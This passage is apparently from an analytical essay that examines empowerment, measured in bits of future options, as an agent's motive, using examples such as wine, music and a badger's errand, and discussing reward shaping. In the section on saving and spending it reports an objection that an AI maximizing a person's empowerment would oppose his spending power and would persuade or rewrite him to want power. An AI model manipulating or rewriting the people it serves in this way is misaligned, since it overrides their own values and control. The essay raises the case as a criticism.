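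A related problem arises when an agent has reached the highest empowerment available in its world. Every plan then has a gain of zero or less. The agent may still act, because the rule selects the best plan even if its gain isn't positive, but all the plans that end at the highest empowerment tie. The agent could sit still, pace up and down, or go out for the evening and restore everything it used by the end of the plan. The agent may therefore use its options, but the rule gives it no reason to.

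Someone who plays a favourite record and puts it back on the shelf can do the same things afterwards as before, so the gain in options is zero. For a badger that constantly loses water, the gain may be slightly negative, because it gets thirstier while it listens. The rule does not favour listening over sitting in silence in either case.

Using an option can also use it up. Suppose a bottle of wine will keep for eight evenings, including tonight. The model records when the agent opens it, and drinking it has no other effect on the agent's options. If the agent waits tonight, it can open the bottle on any of seven later evenings or never, which gives eight outcomes, or 3 bits. If it opens the bottle now, it has 0 bits from the wine. Waiting also leaves more options than drinking on every later evening except the last, when drinking the wine and letting it spoil both leave 0 bits. An agent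 that has waited until then is indifferent between them.

### Needs that return

A defender can reply that living things never stay at their highest level of empowerment for long, because their bodies use up water, food and energy. Suppose an animal has 3 bits of empowerment after drinking and loses 1 bit each day. If it drinks daily, each drink gains it 1 bit, although its total gain over a year is zero. Waiting also has a negative gain, so even a fully hydrated animal may have a reason to stay near water. The sums in the previous examples are therefore compatible with an animal that keeps acting.

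Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a broader argument of this kind. They describe an embodied agent as part of its environment, which can therefore damage its sensors, its limbs and even the process by which it chooses actions. Such an agent drifts towards terminal states, from which it can't recover, unless it works to avoid them. They argue that the need to avoid these states gives the agent priorities and makes some moments matter more than others. An agent that aims to survive long has a reason to maximize empowerment, because greater control gives it more ways to avoid death.

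They also distinguish degrees of irreversibility by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, smashing the jar is not, and a dead agent cannot bring itself back at all. This gives many tasks a natural order. A thirsty animal should drink before it looks at the view, because it can look at the view later only if it survives. The agents in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* showed a simple form of this caution when they usually left in place the blocks that held back the lava.

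The argument is persuasive when survival is at stake but less helpful once the agent is safe. Christov-Moore and colleagues support their view by citing the maximum occupancy agents' direct trips to food. But the agents made these trips when their energy was low and varied their behaviour at other times, which suggests that the need for food determined their behaviour only while they were short of it. A need can also usually be met in several ways, and a measure of options would rate a good dinner and a nutrient drip equally if they restored the same abilities.

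Even when an agent is about to die, empowerment gives it no reason to use its options well. Suppose someone has a week to live and some money in the bank. Every plan longer than a week ends with 0 bits of empowerment, whether the person spends the money on a last trip to the sea or leaves it untouched. Over shorter plans, keeping the money leaves more options. Empowerment gives the person a reason to postpone death if possible, but no reason to take the trip.

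Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent that has learned about irreversibility to be cautious about drastic decisions. They consider this caution a safety advantage, and for powerful AI systems it may well be. But drinking the wine is irreversible too, as are many commitments that people value, such as having a child. An agent that was generally reluctant to close off options would hesitate over these as well as over disastrous choices.

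They also suggest that concern for others can grow out of self-preservation, because cooperation lets agents do things that none could do alone. But in one study they cite, where two agents both had to maintain their bodies to survive, an agent that could merely observe its partner's condition did not care for it. Care emerged only when the agent's own drive included its partner's needs. That study concerned bodily drives, not empowerment, but it suggests that an agent may not help a partner unless helping is one of its own needs.

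### Learning new things to control

The highest level of empowerment can itself rise when an agent discovers new systems to control. If learning changes the agent's goal kernel from G to G′ while it is in state s, its empowerment changes by

Eₙ(G′ | s) − Eₙ(G | s)

This term adds to the earlier sum, which assumed a fixed model. For example, learning to control an independent two-way switch adds 1 bit. An agent that keeps learning can keep making gains indefinitely, which may explain why people practise skills and explore unfamiliar places.

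The selection rule uses the same goal kernel before and after a plan, so it gives no credit for learning. To choose a piano lesson for what it will teach, the agent would have to predict how the lesson will change its model. This seems feasible in one case Ringstrom and Schrater describe, in which an agent combines its model with a new state space and can then evaluate possibilities it has not yet realized. But a complete beginner may not know enough about the piano to predict this.

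Even with a perfect prediction, the gain in options comes from learning to play a piece, not from playing it. A pianist who has mastered a sonata, and whose skill won't fade, gains no options by playing it again. On this account, she has a reason to learn another piece but no reason to play the sonata again, even if she loves it.

### Saving and spending

The same issue came up in the discussion of Cannell's proposal. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that wanted only to make him powerful would oppose his using that power, because he might use it up. It would rather persuade him to want power for its own sake, or rewrite him so that he did. He compared changes in a person's values to water running downhill, and power to an ocean that too many rivers lead to. He would end up with the same goal whether he began as an ordinary human, a sadist or a machine devoted to making paperclips.

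Cannell answered that any conflict between people's empowerment and their values comes from planning over too short a period or caring much less about later benefits than earlier ones. He accepted that his view favours saving and investing over spending.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Cannell argued that most cases of "spending" empowerment convert one kind into another. Money spent on an evening with friends becomes social influence. Another commenter had mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean, and Cannell said that they come back with knowledge and a good story. He admitted some exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone.

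Conversion explains some spending, but only when the exchange is favourable. Take Ringstrom and Schrater's agent that earns ten dollars to get into a club where its friends are. Suppose it could buy any one of eight things with the money, including the ticket, so it has 3 bits of empowerment. If it could do 16 things inside the club, it would gain 1 bit by buying the ticket. If it could do only four, it would lose 1 bit, so by this measure it should stay outside with its money, however much it missed its friends. The tourists raise the same difficulty, since many of them would presumably still want to see the ocean floor if they had to keep the trip secret and learned nothing useful from it.

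The commenter who mentioned the submarine made the more general point that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences even when this reduces their empowerment, as the protesters tied to a tree do. Cannell's defence of preventing suicide doesn't answer this point. In one version, a cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a brain tumour that makes him suicidal, and Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this before it happened. That is a good reason to treat the tumour, but it depends on what Bob wants rather than on how many options he has.

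Another commenter imagined a person with a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. If the box had 1,024 buttons, each leading to a different future, the person would have 10 bits of empowerment but would not know which button to press for the future they wanted.

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell anticipates a version of this problem. Anyone with a keyboard could in principle type a fairly short string that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out what to type. He suggests counting only outcomes that the agent could realistically bring about. This would deal with the encrypted box, but a person who knew what all the buttons did would still need a reason to press one.

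Cannell also suggested matching the system's discount rate to the person's own, so that it would accept losing some later options for the sake of earlier ones. One commenter had pointed out that the system would be short-sighted if its planning period were too short, and would never let people spend their money if it were too long. A suitable discount rate might avoid both problems. But the system would have to learn that rate from the person, and the rate would determine only when to spend, not what to buy.

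### Acts valued as ends

The replies explain much of what people do. Eating and drinking restore options, practice adds new ones, and a party may turn money into friendships that are useful later. But the replies don't explain acts that people value for their own sake, such as playing a familiar record or visiting a dying friend who will never be able to return the favour. Many acts are partly of both kinds. A dinner restores energy and gives pleasure, but only the restored energy contributes to empowerment.

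One response is to deny that anything except empowerment is an end in itself. Cannell comes close when he says that the drives for knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun can all be derived from empowerment, and that video games are popular because they exploit the desire for it. He makes an exception for sexual attraction, because organisms that cared only about empowerment would never mate.

A commenter said the claim about fun could be read in two ways. People might be born wanting empowerment and learn that fun is a way to get it, or they might be born wanting fun because this desire made their ancestors more empowered. The commenter rejected the first reading because people and animals do things for fun long before they could know that it will increase their empowerment. Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second. On that reading, empowerment helps explain why people came to enjoy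 games, but a player can still play only for enjoyment.

A defender could instead add enjoyment to the model. Suppose the model includes the agent's mood, which declines over time and improves with music. If a low mood disables four of the agent's eight skills, listening to music brings a gain of 1 bit. If it disables only two, the gain is 0.42 bits. The agent now has a reason to listen, but only because it will be able to do more afterwards. Anything else that improved its mood equally would be just as good, and the modeller's estimate of how many skills a low mood disables determines the value of music.

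The simplest response is to accept that goals come from something other than empowerment and to use empowerment to help the agent achieve them. Ringstrom and Schrater's method for attaching rewards to the results of skills allows this, and the shaping theorem shows how to do it without making the agent hoard its options. If a designer rewards listening to music and adds a reward for empowerment gain in the form that Ng and colleagues specified, the best policies are still the ones that are best under the original reward.

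In this arrangement, empowerment is a first guess about which states are useful. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates include the potential. Klassen notes that learning would be easiest if the potential equalled the true value of each state. Empowerment would therefore be a good potential for tasks in which states with more options are better, but a poor one for a task like going to a concert, which uses up the ticket.

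A defender can also say that an artificial agent with no ends of its own makes no mistake by ignoring music. This seems right, and such an agent could still maintain itself and learn new skills. But it would have no reason to run the errand in Ringstrom and Schrater's main example, which finishes with the badger giving its honey and flowers to a friend. Unless the friend can do something in return, the gift leaves the badger with fewer options. A defender has to show how the badger later gains at least as many options as it gave up, or accept that the badger has a goal that does not come from empowerment.
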